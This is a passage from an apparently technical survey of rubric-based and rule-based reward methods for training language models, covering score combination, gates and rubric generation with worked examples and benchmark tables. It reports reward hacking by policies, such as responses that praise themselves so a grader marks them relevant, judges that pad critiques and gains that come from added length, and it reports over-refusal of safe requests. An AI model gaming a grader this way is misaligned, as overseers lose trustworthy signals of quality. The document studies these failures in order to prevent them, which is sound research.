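One of Gunjal and colleagues' examples shows how the wording of a rubric can change which answer wins. A model wrote this rubric, but a person could easily make the same mistakes. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. With the weights for explicit totals, the rubric is:

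| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation before noting the reduced dose | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 |
| Pitfall: "Does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection | 0.9 |

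Suppose one response briefly recommends 150 units and explains the risk of going faster. Another calls for caution and works through the formula with the patient's values, but then recommends all 780 units at once. Their scores depend on how the judge reads two of the criteria:

| How the judge reads the rubric | Safe response | Full-dose response |
|---|---|---|
| As its author presumably intended | 0.49 | 0.38 |
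| Credits the calculation without the reduced dose | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Also takes "Does not mention the risks" literally | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The criterion about showing the calculation has two requirements, so a judge has to decide how to score a response that meets only one. Splitting it into two criteria would remove this ambiguity.

The pitfall is ambiguous in another way. The paper says a response satisfies a pitfall, and earns points, by avoiding the mistake it describes. But the instructions for writing rubrics ask for pitfalls that begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". If the judge received that wording unchanged, a response could earn 0.9 for leaving out a safety warning. This might help explain why removing the pitfalls made no difference to the trained policy, although Gunjal and colleagues think models are bad at anticipating common mistakes.

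Overlap between criteria makes both problems worse. Applying the formula, showing the calculation and using the patient's values largely measure the same thing, yet together they are worth 2.4 of the 5.3 available points, while recommending the right dose is worth 1.0. The arithmetic counts for more than twice as much as the dose, an unintended result of the rubric's author writing three criteria for it.

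Missing criteria are harder to find because the scores don't reveal them. InclusionMed sorted 2,331 criteria and checkpoints from its benchmarks by what they assess. About 52% concern medical accuracy, 8.6% concern gathering or clarifying information, and 1.2% concern adapting advice to the patient's circumstances and the resources available. A policy trained on a similar mixture would gain little reward from asking whether the patient can afford a treatment or reach a hospital.

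A rubric's author can find some gaps in it by reading the policy's outputs, as ActReview does with sampled attempts. But Ma and colleagues freeze each rubric before reinforcement learning starts, so the rubric has no criterion against reward hacking that appears later.

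## How are rubric scores combined with a scalar reward?

A scalar reward model can cover some of what a rubric leaves out, because it learns from people's choices, which they don't have to explain. Developers can add the two scores or train the scalar model on the rubric's criteria.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI developed a way to add rubric scores to a scalar reward for safety training, where preference labels had caused problems. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe annotators who, when a message was about self-harm, favoured replies that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Fixing such mistakes usually requires new labels, but the OpenAI team instead described the behaviour they wanted using propositions, which are short true-or-false statements about a response, such as that it contains a short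 apology or that it criticizes the user.

A language model answers yes or no to each proposition, and the probability of "yes" becomes a feature φ between 0 and 1. The total reward is

total reward = scalar score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

The scalar model in this formula was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which included unsafe requests. The weights w determine how much each proposition adds or subtracts.

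Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. The scalar model prefers the response that gives instructions. The weights are +2.5 for refusing, −1.0 for scolding and −1.5 for disallowed content:

| Response | Scalar score | Added by the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuses politely | 0.5 | +2.5 | 3.0 |
| Refuses and scolds the user | 0.2 | +2.5 − 1.0 | 1.7 |

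The rules depend on the request, since refusing a harmless question is a mistake. A program therefore has to sort the requests first. When it marked a request as one the policy should answer, human annotators agreed 85% of the time, so some requests were probably scored by the wrong rules.

### Fitting the weights

People write the propositions and decide which combinations are better, but a program finds the weights. For each training request, a language model writes four responses to order: one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. The rules rank them, and the program looks for weights that make the total reward follow that ranking. It minimizes a hinge loss, which for each pair is

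loss = max(0, 1 − (total of the better response − total of the worse response))

With all the weights at zero, the three pairs of responses about the break-in have losses of 0.7 (polite refusal against scolding), 2.5 (polite refusal against instructions) and 2.8 (scolding against instructions), an average of 2.0. With the weights in the example, the gaps are 1.3, 2.5 and 1.2, so every loss is zero. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the hinge loss for a pair is zero once the gap reaches 1.

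The scalar model stays fixed and each kind of request has only about 20 weights, so fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 requests of each kind were enough. The researchers also labelled 518 responses by hand, which they used to tune the instructions for the model that checks the propositions, not to fit the weights. The size of that model mattered a great deal: the largest judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly, and the next largest 74.8%.

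Mu and colleagues trained one policy with the helpfulness model alone, one with human safety preferences added to the reward model's data, and one with rule-based rewards. Human evaluators judged the first two columns, and the propositions themselves supplied the last:

| Training | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Free of disallowed content, 790 unsafe requests from real chats |
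|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 69.3 |
| With human safety preferences | 100.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.0 |

The paper's headline F1 score, which combines the first two columns, is 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 95.8 for the helpfulness model alone, a difference within the margin of error. The last column is much better evidence of a benefit. It relies on the same propositions as the reward, but results from Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, also improved from 85.7% to 95.2%.

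The scalar score still helped. When the researchers used only the rules for the safety-related requests, the policy refused slightly more safe requests.

### Getting the scales right

Adding the scores works only if they are on comparable scales. If a retrained scalar model spread its scores three times as widely, the three break-in responses would score 6.0, 1.5 and 0.6. The old weights would then give totals of 4.5, 4.0 and 2.1, and the policy would learn to give instructions. The weights must be refitted whenever the scalar model changes.

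Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, which shows how much the scale matters. They gave an ideal response 1 point, a response with minor faults of style 1/3, and one with disallowed content −1, then ran the same experiment with everything multiplied by ten:

| Weights | Refusals in the ideal style | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.0 | 84.9 | 95.6 |
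| Set by hand | 2.9 | 96.2 | 90.3 |
| Set by hand, times ten | 67.5 | 98.6 | 87.7 |
| Fitted | 76.7 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

With the small weights, the policy mostly learned to avoid disallowed content but hardly ever refused in the right style. A perfect refusal earned only two thirds of a point more than a clumsy one, and the scalar score probably varied by more than that. Multiplying the weights by ten fixed the style but also led to more unnecessary refusals. The paper's table seems to swap the headings of the last two columns for these runs, so the figures here follow its text.

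The same problem arises when a rubric score between 0 and 1 is added to an unbounded scalar score. Say three responses have rubric scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and scalar scores of 3, 5 and 4. The sums are 3.9, 5.6 and 4.3, which rank the responses the same way as the scalar scores alone. One remedy is to normalize each set of scores within the group before adding them, as GRPO does with rewards. The sums are then 0, 1.22 and −1.22, so the response with the best rubric score moves from last place to second.

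But this remedy can magnify noise. If the scalar scores had been 4.00, 4.02 and 4.01, the result would be the same, and a difference of 0.02 in the scalar score would count as much as the difference between rubric scores of 0.3 and 0.9. This is a problem for scalar models that give different scores to equally good responses.

A score's published weight is therefore a poor guide to its influence. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, the reward is 0.5 times the rubric score, plus 0.2 times a format score, 0.2 times a citation score and 0.1 times a score for using search. If two reports differ by 0.1 on the rubric and by 0.5 on citations, the citation score contributes twice as much as the rubric score to the difference in reward. Once every report has perfect formatting, the format score no longer affects the advantages.

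### Rubric, overall impression and code

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, avoid unlimited scores by using three scores that all run from 0 to 1:

- The rubric score, s_r, comes from a judge that marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The score is the weighted average.
- The global score, s_g, is the judge's overall mark from 0 to 10, divided by 10. The judge gives it without the rubric.
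- The code score, s_c, is the share of small programs that the response passes. These check requirements such as a word limit or a forbidden word.

GPT-5 writes the rubric and another model writes the programs from the prompt alone, before training starts, so every response to a prompt faces the same criteria. The reward is

reward = (s_r + s_c + α s_g) / (2 + α)

where α sets the influence of the overall mark. If a prompt has nothing a program can check, s_c drops out and the denominator becomes 1 + α. In policy training, α shrinks steadily, because the researchers expect overall impressions to be more useful early on.

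The overall mark comes from a prompted judge, so this is not strictly a combination with a scalar reward model, but it does test whether a holistic score adds anything to a rubric. On RewardBench 2, adding the overall mark raised the rubric's score from 77.0 to 84.7. The overall mark alone scored 80.0, and all three together scored 85.1. The Skywork V2 scalar model scored 84.1 on the same benchmark, and on RM-Bench it scored 92.8, compared with 91.1 for the full combination.

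The researchers then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with different rewards. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, and WritingBench tests writing:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork V2 scalar model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall mark | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 58.4 |
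| Rubric, overall mark and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Adding the overall mark to the rubric helped much less here than on RewardBench 2. The code score helped most on IFEval, which is unsurprising since both check the same kinds of requirement. The scalar model didn't help on IFEval, but on writing it was nearly as good as the full combination and takes far less compute. Weng and colleagues didn't run the obvious next experiment, replacing the overall mark with a rescaled scalar score.

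They acknowledge that their formula cannot handle severe disagreement. With α at 1 and no code score, a response that meets every criterion but gets an overall mark of 2 out of 10 earns 0.6, the same as a response that scores 0.6 on both. In the first case, there is probably a problem with either the response or the rubric, which the average hides.

### Counting the same thing twice

Scores that measure overlapping qualities give those qualities extra weight. If a prompt asks for fewer than 100 words, a program may check the limit, the rubric may include it as a criterion, and the judge may consider it in the overall mark. With α at 1, failing the program's only check lowers the reward by a third of its maximum. If the same failure also takes a tenth off the rubric score and two points off the overall mark, the total loss is 0.43 of the maximum.

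Adding a rubric score to a scalar reward is likely to reward length twice, because rubric totals and some scalar models both favour longer responses. An explicit length penalty can offset this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of reward hacking with rubrics, deducts up to 0.5 from the reward during training as a response grows from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens.

OpenAI's fitting procedure limits the problem because the loss depends on the total reward. If the scalar model already ranks polite refusals well above scolding ones, the loss is zero even without the rules, so their weights can stay small. The procedure can correct only for qualities that vary in the fitting data, so it can't correct for length if no pair differs in length.

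### Gates

A gate is an alternative to a sum. It works like the hard constraint on recommending aspirin, but here it applies to a scalar score:

reward = scalar score if every required criterion holds, otherwise a fixed low value

In the break-in example, a gate against disallowed content would reject the instructions no matter how highly the scalar model scored them. This avoids the need to balance weights, and the gate would still reject the instructions if the scalar model's scale later changed.

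The fixed value for a failed response has to be below any score that an acceptable response might get. Zero, the obvious choice for a rubric, can be too high because scalar scores have no natural zero. For example, the early Skywork model scored a correct answer about Wimbledon at −1.3, so a failed response given 0 would rank above it.

Gates also make the checker's errors more harmful. If a model checks each proposition with 93.6% accuracy and its errors are independent, a perfect response would fail a gate with five propositions 28% of the time. In a sum, one wrong check changes the score only by that proposition's weight. Gates therefore work best when limited to a few requirements that a program or model can check reliably.

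The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a gate of this reliable kind, applied to response length. In some phases of training, a response receives its reward only if it stays within a token budget based on the lengths of earlier correct solutions to the same problem. The gate applies only once the policy solves the problem often enough, so the policy isn't pushed to be brief before it can find the answer. The gate is off in the other phases, because a policy trained only under a tight budget learned to cut its reasoning short even when it was allowed more tokens. The method shortened output by 25% to 30% with little effect on accuracy.

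### Training the scalar model on rated attributes

The other approach builds the criteria into the scalar model, so there is nothing to add at scoring time. It needs training data that covers the criteria evenly, which is easy to get wrong. In OpenAI's first attempt at a reward model with human safety preferences, only a third of the safe requests had an example of a bad refusal. The resulting policy refused every safe request in the test. The team had to add refusals to the data by hand to get a usable baseline.

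Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give one backbone two reward heads. One learns from preference pairs. The other predicts annotators' ratings of attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The loss is a plain sum:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + squared error of the predicted ratings

The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets, which is useful because ratings are scarcer.

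These are RewardBench scores for two small backbones, trained on 40,000 preference pairs and about 20,000 rated responses from HelpSteer2:

| Head used for scoring | Backbone | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Gemma, 2 billion | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Attributes, averaged | Gemma, 2 billion | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Attributes, averaged | Mistral, 7 billion | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Both heads gained, although joint training also means more data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

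The researchers also tested for reward hacking, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. On prompts like the reward model's training data, the gold score rose and then fell when they trained a policy with the ordinary scalar model, but kept rising with the jointly trained model. The preference head alone did about as well as the average of both heads, so a developer could discard the attribute head after training. This also suggests that the ratings help by improving the backbone's hidden states, much as critiques helped the reward head in Joint Reward Modeling.

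Adding the scores of two separately trained models worked less well. In one best-of-N test, the sum did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weaker. Averaging attributes is also a crude way to score a response. For example, HelpSteer2's verbosity rating rises with the amount of detail, so including it in the average rewards longer responses.

### RLBFF: one principle at a time

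A fixed set of attributes can't cover every criterion a rubric might include. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains models whose input includes the criterion. Given a prompt, a response and a principle such as "clarity of expression", the model outputs whether the response satisfies the principle.

Researchers at Nvidia derived the principles from the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments. A language model extracted each principle, along with a yes-or-no judgment on it and the passage that supported it. The researchers kept a principle only if all three annotators had raised something similar. This cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000. Human checkers agreed with 88.9% of a sample.

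Two models learned from this data. One answers at once, and the other reasons first. For both, the reward is

reward = log p(Yes) − log p(No)

Wang and colleagues call the fast model scalar. It has no reward head, but a judge that answers at once works in nearly the same way. The table also includes an ordinary scalar model that they trained on the same prompts and responses. PrincipleBench is their own test, with 487 pairs in which one response satisfies a stated principle and the other doesn't. A node has eight H100 GPUs:

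| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench | Time per task | Training, node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 70 billion | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 | under 0.1 s | 30 |
| Principles, answers at once, 70 billion | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 | under 0.1 s | 24 |
| Principles, reasons first, 32 billion | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 | over 10 s | 512 |

The fast model has most of the reasoning model's advantage on the first two benchmarks while using about a hundredth of the time and a twentieth of the training compute. The two models have different backbones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

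Part of the fast model's lead over Bradley-Terry depends on which principle it is given. The researchers chose one for each category of test. With "accuracy of information" for every category, its JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 70.9, only two points above the Bradley-Terry model. Some of their choices are odd, such as "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning problems. That principle has no obvious connection with logic puzzles, and they may have chosen it only because it scored well. A developer choosing principles without a benchmark would probably see a smaller gain.

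The reasoning model's low score on PrincipleBench is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness, but the reasoning model also scored lower on the pairs that test factual accuracy, 84.0 to 89.4. PrincipleBench comes from the same annotation project as the training data, so this may be another case of models that answer immediately doing better on familiar data.

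Using log-probabilities also spreads out rewards that would otherwise be nearly equal. When four answers had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.01, the advantage was 0.59 for the answers at 0.99 and 0.56 for the one at 0.98. With the new formula, these become 0.64 and 0.46. This helps only if the difference between 0.99 and 0.98 is meaningful, and after a critique it often isn't.

The team used the reasoning model to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, which took 864 node-hours. The reasoning model graded each response on a single principle, attached to the prompt but hidden from the policy. The policy's score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 for training with the Bradley-Terry model. The team used the fast model to train a different policy, Llama 3.3 70B, whose score rose from 5.7 to 11.9. The paper attributes the lower final score to the lack of reasoning,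 but the two policies started so far apart that these runs can't show which reward model is better for training.

### What laboratories report

Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes combining automatic checks with a judge. Where a program can verify the answer, the result of the check is the reward. For writing and other open-ended tasks, the model acts as the judge and compares its own responses in pairs against three kinds of rubric: core rubrics with the company's general values, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that people wrote for particular instructions. Some criteria can be mandatory, but the judge decides how to weigh the rest, so there is no fixed sum.

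During training, the judge keeps learning from responses to problems with known answers. Moonshot expects better judgment on those problems to carry over to tasks without right answers, which is plausible for a factual explanation but less so for a poem. For complex instructions, the company adds a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. This gives limited protection against text written to impress the judge.

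By February 2026, Moonshot was using generative judges on top of verified rewards to train Kimi K2.5 in coding and search as well as chat. A program can check that code works, while the judge assesses helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to make reward hacking harder. The report's description of these judges doesn't include a formula for combining their scores with the verified reward.

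Other companies seem to be doing something similar. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek reports using rubrics and a generative reward model for hard-to-verify tasks in DeepSeek-V4, and GLM-5's developers list criteria such as creativity and consistency for chat and role-play. The survey adds that companies often document these practices only partly. In these accounts, the judge mostly replaces the scalar model in OpenAI's sum, and automatic checks provide the other half of the reward. It is unclear from these accounts whether a scalar model still plays some part, or how much each score contributes to the finished policy.

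## Where do rubrics come from when nobody has written one?

Expert rubrics take a lot of skilled work. HealthBench needed 262 physicians. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used 33,554 expert-written criteria to cover 1,864 training prompts in science and mathematics, far fewer than the tens of thousands that policies often train on.

A language model can write a rubric from the prompt alone, but the rubric may miss what separates good responses from bad ones. Researchers therefore derive criteria from people's critiques, from preference pairs, or from the policy's responses during training.

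### From human critiques

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, start with the critiques that annotators wrote for HelpSteer3. RM-NLHF reduced the comparison with each human critique to a single similarity score. EnGRICH breaks the human critique into key points, which are specific claims that a good critique should make, such as "Response B gives a false cause". The method has four parts:

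1. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a reference list of key points.
2. A generator learns to write such a list, with one to five key points, from the prompt and the two responses. Its input doesn't include the human critique or the label, so it also works on pairs that nobody has explained.
3. A verifier compares the judge's critique with the list and marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. A vague or partial mention counts as missing, and a claim that contradicts the key point counts as incorrect.
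4. The judge trains with GRPO on a reward that includes these marks.

If m key points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, then

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a critique matches three key points, misses one and gets one wrong. Its precision is 3/4, because it was right on three of the four points it addressed. Its recall is 3/5, and its Keypoint-F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the point it got wrong, the score would be 6/8, or 0.75, so a mistake lowers the score more than an omission does.

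As in RM-NLHF, an unreadable verdict gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. A right verdict gets 1 + λ × Keypoint-F1, where λ sets the weight of the critique. Suppose λ is 1 and four critiques of the blue-sky responses all pick A. If only the verdict were rewarded, every critique would have an advantage of zero. EnGRICH subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so Keypoint-F1 scores of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 give advantages of 0.45, 0.25, −0.15 and −0.55. A critique that praised A only for its length would probably score 0, so training would discourage it.

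Keypoint-F1 counts only mistakes about the listed key points, so a critique can add irrelevant or false claims about anything else without losing reward. RM-NLHF's judge exploited a similar gap by listing more and more arguments. Li and colleagues report that EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those from other methods, but they trained for only one pass through the data.

The key points also help when all eight critiques of a pair reach the wrong verdict, a case that would otherwise give no training signal. The judge revises one of these critiques after reading the key points and their marks, without seeing the right verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original, and the judge learns to write it without the hints.

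The generator also keeps learning. It gets a higher reward when scoring with its key points puts critiques with right verdicts above critiques with wrong ones. On pairs with human critiques, its key points should also rank critiques with equally good verdicts in the same order as the reference list does. The verifier stays fixed. Developers can discard the generator and the verifier after training, so the judge is no slower to use.

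### What EnGRICH adds

Of the 60,000 preference pairs in the training data, 12,000 had human critiques. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Judge training | Qwen3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Li and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time from the Gemma judge. The last column gives the percentage of right verdicts whose critiques had too little in common with the human ones, according to GPT-5.5:

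| Version | Benchmark average | Unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3 | 17.1 |
| No Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| No hints after failed groups | 69.3 | 19.9 |
| Key points used only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1 |
| Generator frozen after its initial training | 66.7 | 23.0 |

Keypoint-F1 improved the critiques most, but continuing to train the generator improved accuracy most. With a frozen generator, the judge scored slightly lower than one trained on verdicts alone. With key points on only the 12,000 explained pairs, it scored no higher than the verdict-only judge. Most of the accuracy gain therefore depends on adapting the generator to pairs that have only a label. The human critiques also helped, since raising their number from zero to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 pairs improved both accuracy and critique quality.

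The gains carried over to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, which trained for 100 steps with each Gemma judge:

| Judge used for the reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained on the verdict alone | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

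The IFEval result is the most convincing because a program checks the answers, so a judge's preferences can't influence the score. EnGRICH was the only one of these methods that improved the IFEval score.

### From preference pairs

Most preference pairs come without critiques. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues give a language model the prompt, both responses and the label showing which response won, and have it write a rubric that explains the choice. The criteria are either hard rules, which the prompt states outright, or principles, which describe more general qualities.

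In one example, the prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the other is "I did not hear from you". The hard rule is to negate the sentence. One principle is to preserve the original meaning apart from the negation, which only the preferred response does. A model given only the prompt might not have produced that criterion.

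The same model then judges the pair with the rubric in its input, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the label. They use the rubrics they keep to train two models. A generator learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, so it can't tailor the criteria to either response, and a judge learns to use the rubric to pick the better response.

With 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, this pair averaged 70.1% on ten tests, mostly of chat and instruction following. An untrained Qwen3 model that wrote and applied its own rubrics averaged 57.7%, and a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 61.7%. (The gain of 8.4% that the paper reports over RM-R1 is in percentage points.)

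For science and medical prompts, two scalar reward models, rather than people, supplied the labels by ranking the responses. The rubrics for those prompts put the scalar models' preferences into words, and may also present a scalar model's bias as a reasonable criterion.

### Training the generator and the judge in turn

In OpenRubrics, the generator and the judge learn by imitation, and neither gets a reward when a new rubric leads to the right verdict. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, add that reward. Their method, Rubric-ARM, starts from models trained by imitation and then repeats two phases:

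1. The generator stays fixed and writes one rubric for each prompt. The judge trains with GRPO and earns a reward for the right verdict, plus a format reward for addressing every criterion.
2. The judge stays fixed. The generator trains with GRPO and earns 1 if the judge reaches the right verdict with its rubric, and 0 if not.

Training alternates between the rubric generator and the judge because training both at once would make each adapt to a model that was still changing. A rubric that worked at one step could fail at the next because the judge had changed, and the generator would wrongly learn to avoid it.

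Training starts with the judge because the generator's reward depends on it. If the judge often misapplies criteria, a good rubric may earn no reward. Xu and colleagues also prove that the generator's updates vary more by chance than the judge's, assuming the generator's gradients are not too small compared with the judge's. With the rubrics fixed, the judge's updates vary only because its verdicts are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The generator's updates vary for that reason too, but also because different rubrics lead to right verdicts at different rates.

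Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the same ten tests, compared with 70.1% for the OpenRubrics models. Training the generator before the judge lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4%. About 70% of that drop came from one test of 160 prompts with precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. On the other nine tests, the training order changed the average by less than a point, so the evidence for training the judge first is weaker than it appears from the overall averages.

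A hard rule can change which response a judge prefers. In one example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent, and one of two responses discusses armed conflict instead. An earlier judge preferred that response for its detail. Rubric-ARM's generator wrote a rule that the response must address thumb wars, and the judge then chose the other response.

Xu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO. The judge compared each response with the policy's greedy response twice, once in each order, and the response earned half a point for each win. The policy's average on seven measures of instruction following and chat rose from 46.8 to 55.4 with this judge and to 52.3 with RM-R1.

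### Scoring one response without ties

Rubric-ARM still compares two responses. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator and the judge in turn to score each response separately, which makes the scores easier to use as rewards.

The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is a weighted average of the answers. When the answers are just yes or no, many responses tie. Rubric-ARROW therefore replaces each answer with the difference between the judge's probabilities for "true" and "false":

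score = sum of wₖ(pₖ(true) − pₖ(false)) / sum of wₖ

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with equal weights and each of two responses meets two of them. With yes-or-no answers, both score 0.67. If the differences in probability between yes and no are 0.98, 0.90 and −0.20 for the first response and 0.60, −0.90 and 0.80 for the second, they score 0.56 and 0.17.

The judge learns from preference pairs in much the same way as IRPM. It gets a reward for each score of the preferred response that is above the rejected response's average, and for each score of the rejected response that is below the preferred response's average. The generator gets a reward when its rubric leads to a higher score for the preferred response, minus a penalty if the rubric is long or repetitive.

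In Jiang and colleagues' tests on two benchmarks, the probabilities helped more on InfoBench than on IFBench. On InfoBench, yes-or-no answers tied on 140 of 488 pairs, and the probabilities resolved 98 of those ties correctly. On IFBench, they resolved only 68 of 115 ties correctly, while random numbers resolved 67.

The researchers argue that the probabilities are still better because random numbers also made many correct verdicts wrong. But a developer would have no reason to randomize verdicts that weren't tied. Keeping those verdicts and flipping a coin for each tie would give about 78% accuracy on InfoBench and 70% on IFBench. The probabilities gave 84% and 71%, a clear gain on InfoBench but almost none on IFBench.

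Rubric-ARROW averaged 73.1% on the ten tests. Jiang and colleagues describe this as the best result among the open models they compare, but their comparison omits Rubric-ARM, which averaged 74.8%. Scoring responses separately seems to lower accuracy slightly here.

Training with Rubric-ARROW raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy's average score on six measures from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.0 for an early Skywork scalar model and 63.6 for a version of Rubric-ARROW without reinforcement learning. In a best-of-N test on 100 prompts, the Skywork model's choices got worse once it had more than eight responses to choose from. Rubric-ARROW's choices stayed close to the best available, according to a stronger language model.

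### Adding criteria during policy training

Rezaei and colleagues cite policies that learned to praise themselves, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which led the grader to mark the advice as relevant. A fixed rubric misses such faults, so they add criteria during training:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight responses, and an earlier version of the policy writes eight more.
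2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs. It looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights.
3. It removes duplicates, which usually leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A grader scores the policy's responses on the original and new criteria together, and the policy trains with GRPO.

The new criteria apply to every response in the group, so the comparison within the group stays fair. The published algorithm keeps them for only one step. The next time the same prompt comes up, o3-mini starts again from the original rubric and the policy's current responses.

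The experiment also compares human-written with model-written rubrics. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained separately on general and expert prompts. The first two columns give its scores on new prompts with human-written rubrics, and the others come from the policy trained on general prompts:

| Reward | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
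|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 58.8 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Model-written rubric | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written, plus a fixed general list | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
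| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Human-written rubrics beat model-written ones by about two points on both sets of new prompts, but the rubrics used to score those tests were also written by people under the same guidelines. The difference is less consistent on other tests. Human-written rubrics led by seven points on AlpacaEval, but the lead disappeared after controlling for length. Gunjal and colleagues found no clear difference between human-written rubrics and those a model wrote from a reference answer.

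The human-written rubric plus criteria from comparisons gave the best result in every column, but longer responses explain much of the largest gain. Training with this combination raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points over the untrained policy, but raised the length-controlled score by only 2.2. The human-written rubric alone raised the AlpacaEval score by 16 points and added nothing to the length-controlled score.

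Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so new criteria that halve this weight also halve the largest possible error. New criteria help in this way only if people care about them. No preference labels are used at this point, so o3-mini's output alone determines which differences matter and which response is better on each.

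### Splitting broad criteria

A criterion that every response meets can't help to rank them. In Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, this is the starting point for a method that improves a rubric before anyone uses it:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For the sky prompt, "explains the cause" might become "names scattering" and "says that air scatters blue light more than red".
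3. Two filters remove bad criteria. One rejects a criterion if it favours a response by the small Llama 3 8B over one by GPT-4o, and the other rejects criteria that repeat existing ones.
4. The process stops after 15 rejections.

On JudgeBench, this expanded the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Longer rubrics are more likely to count the same quality several times, so the method also estimates from unlabelled responses how strongly the criteria's results are correlated, and gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is independent of both, the weights are about 0.73, 0.73 and 1. The overlapping pair then counts about 1.45 times as much as the third criterion instead of twice as much.

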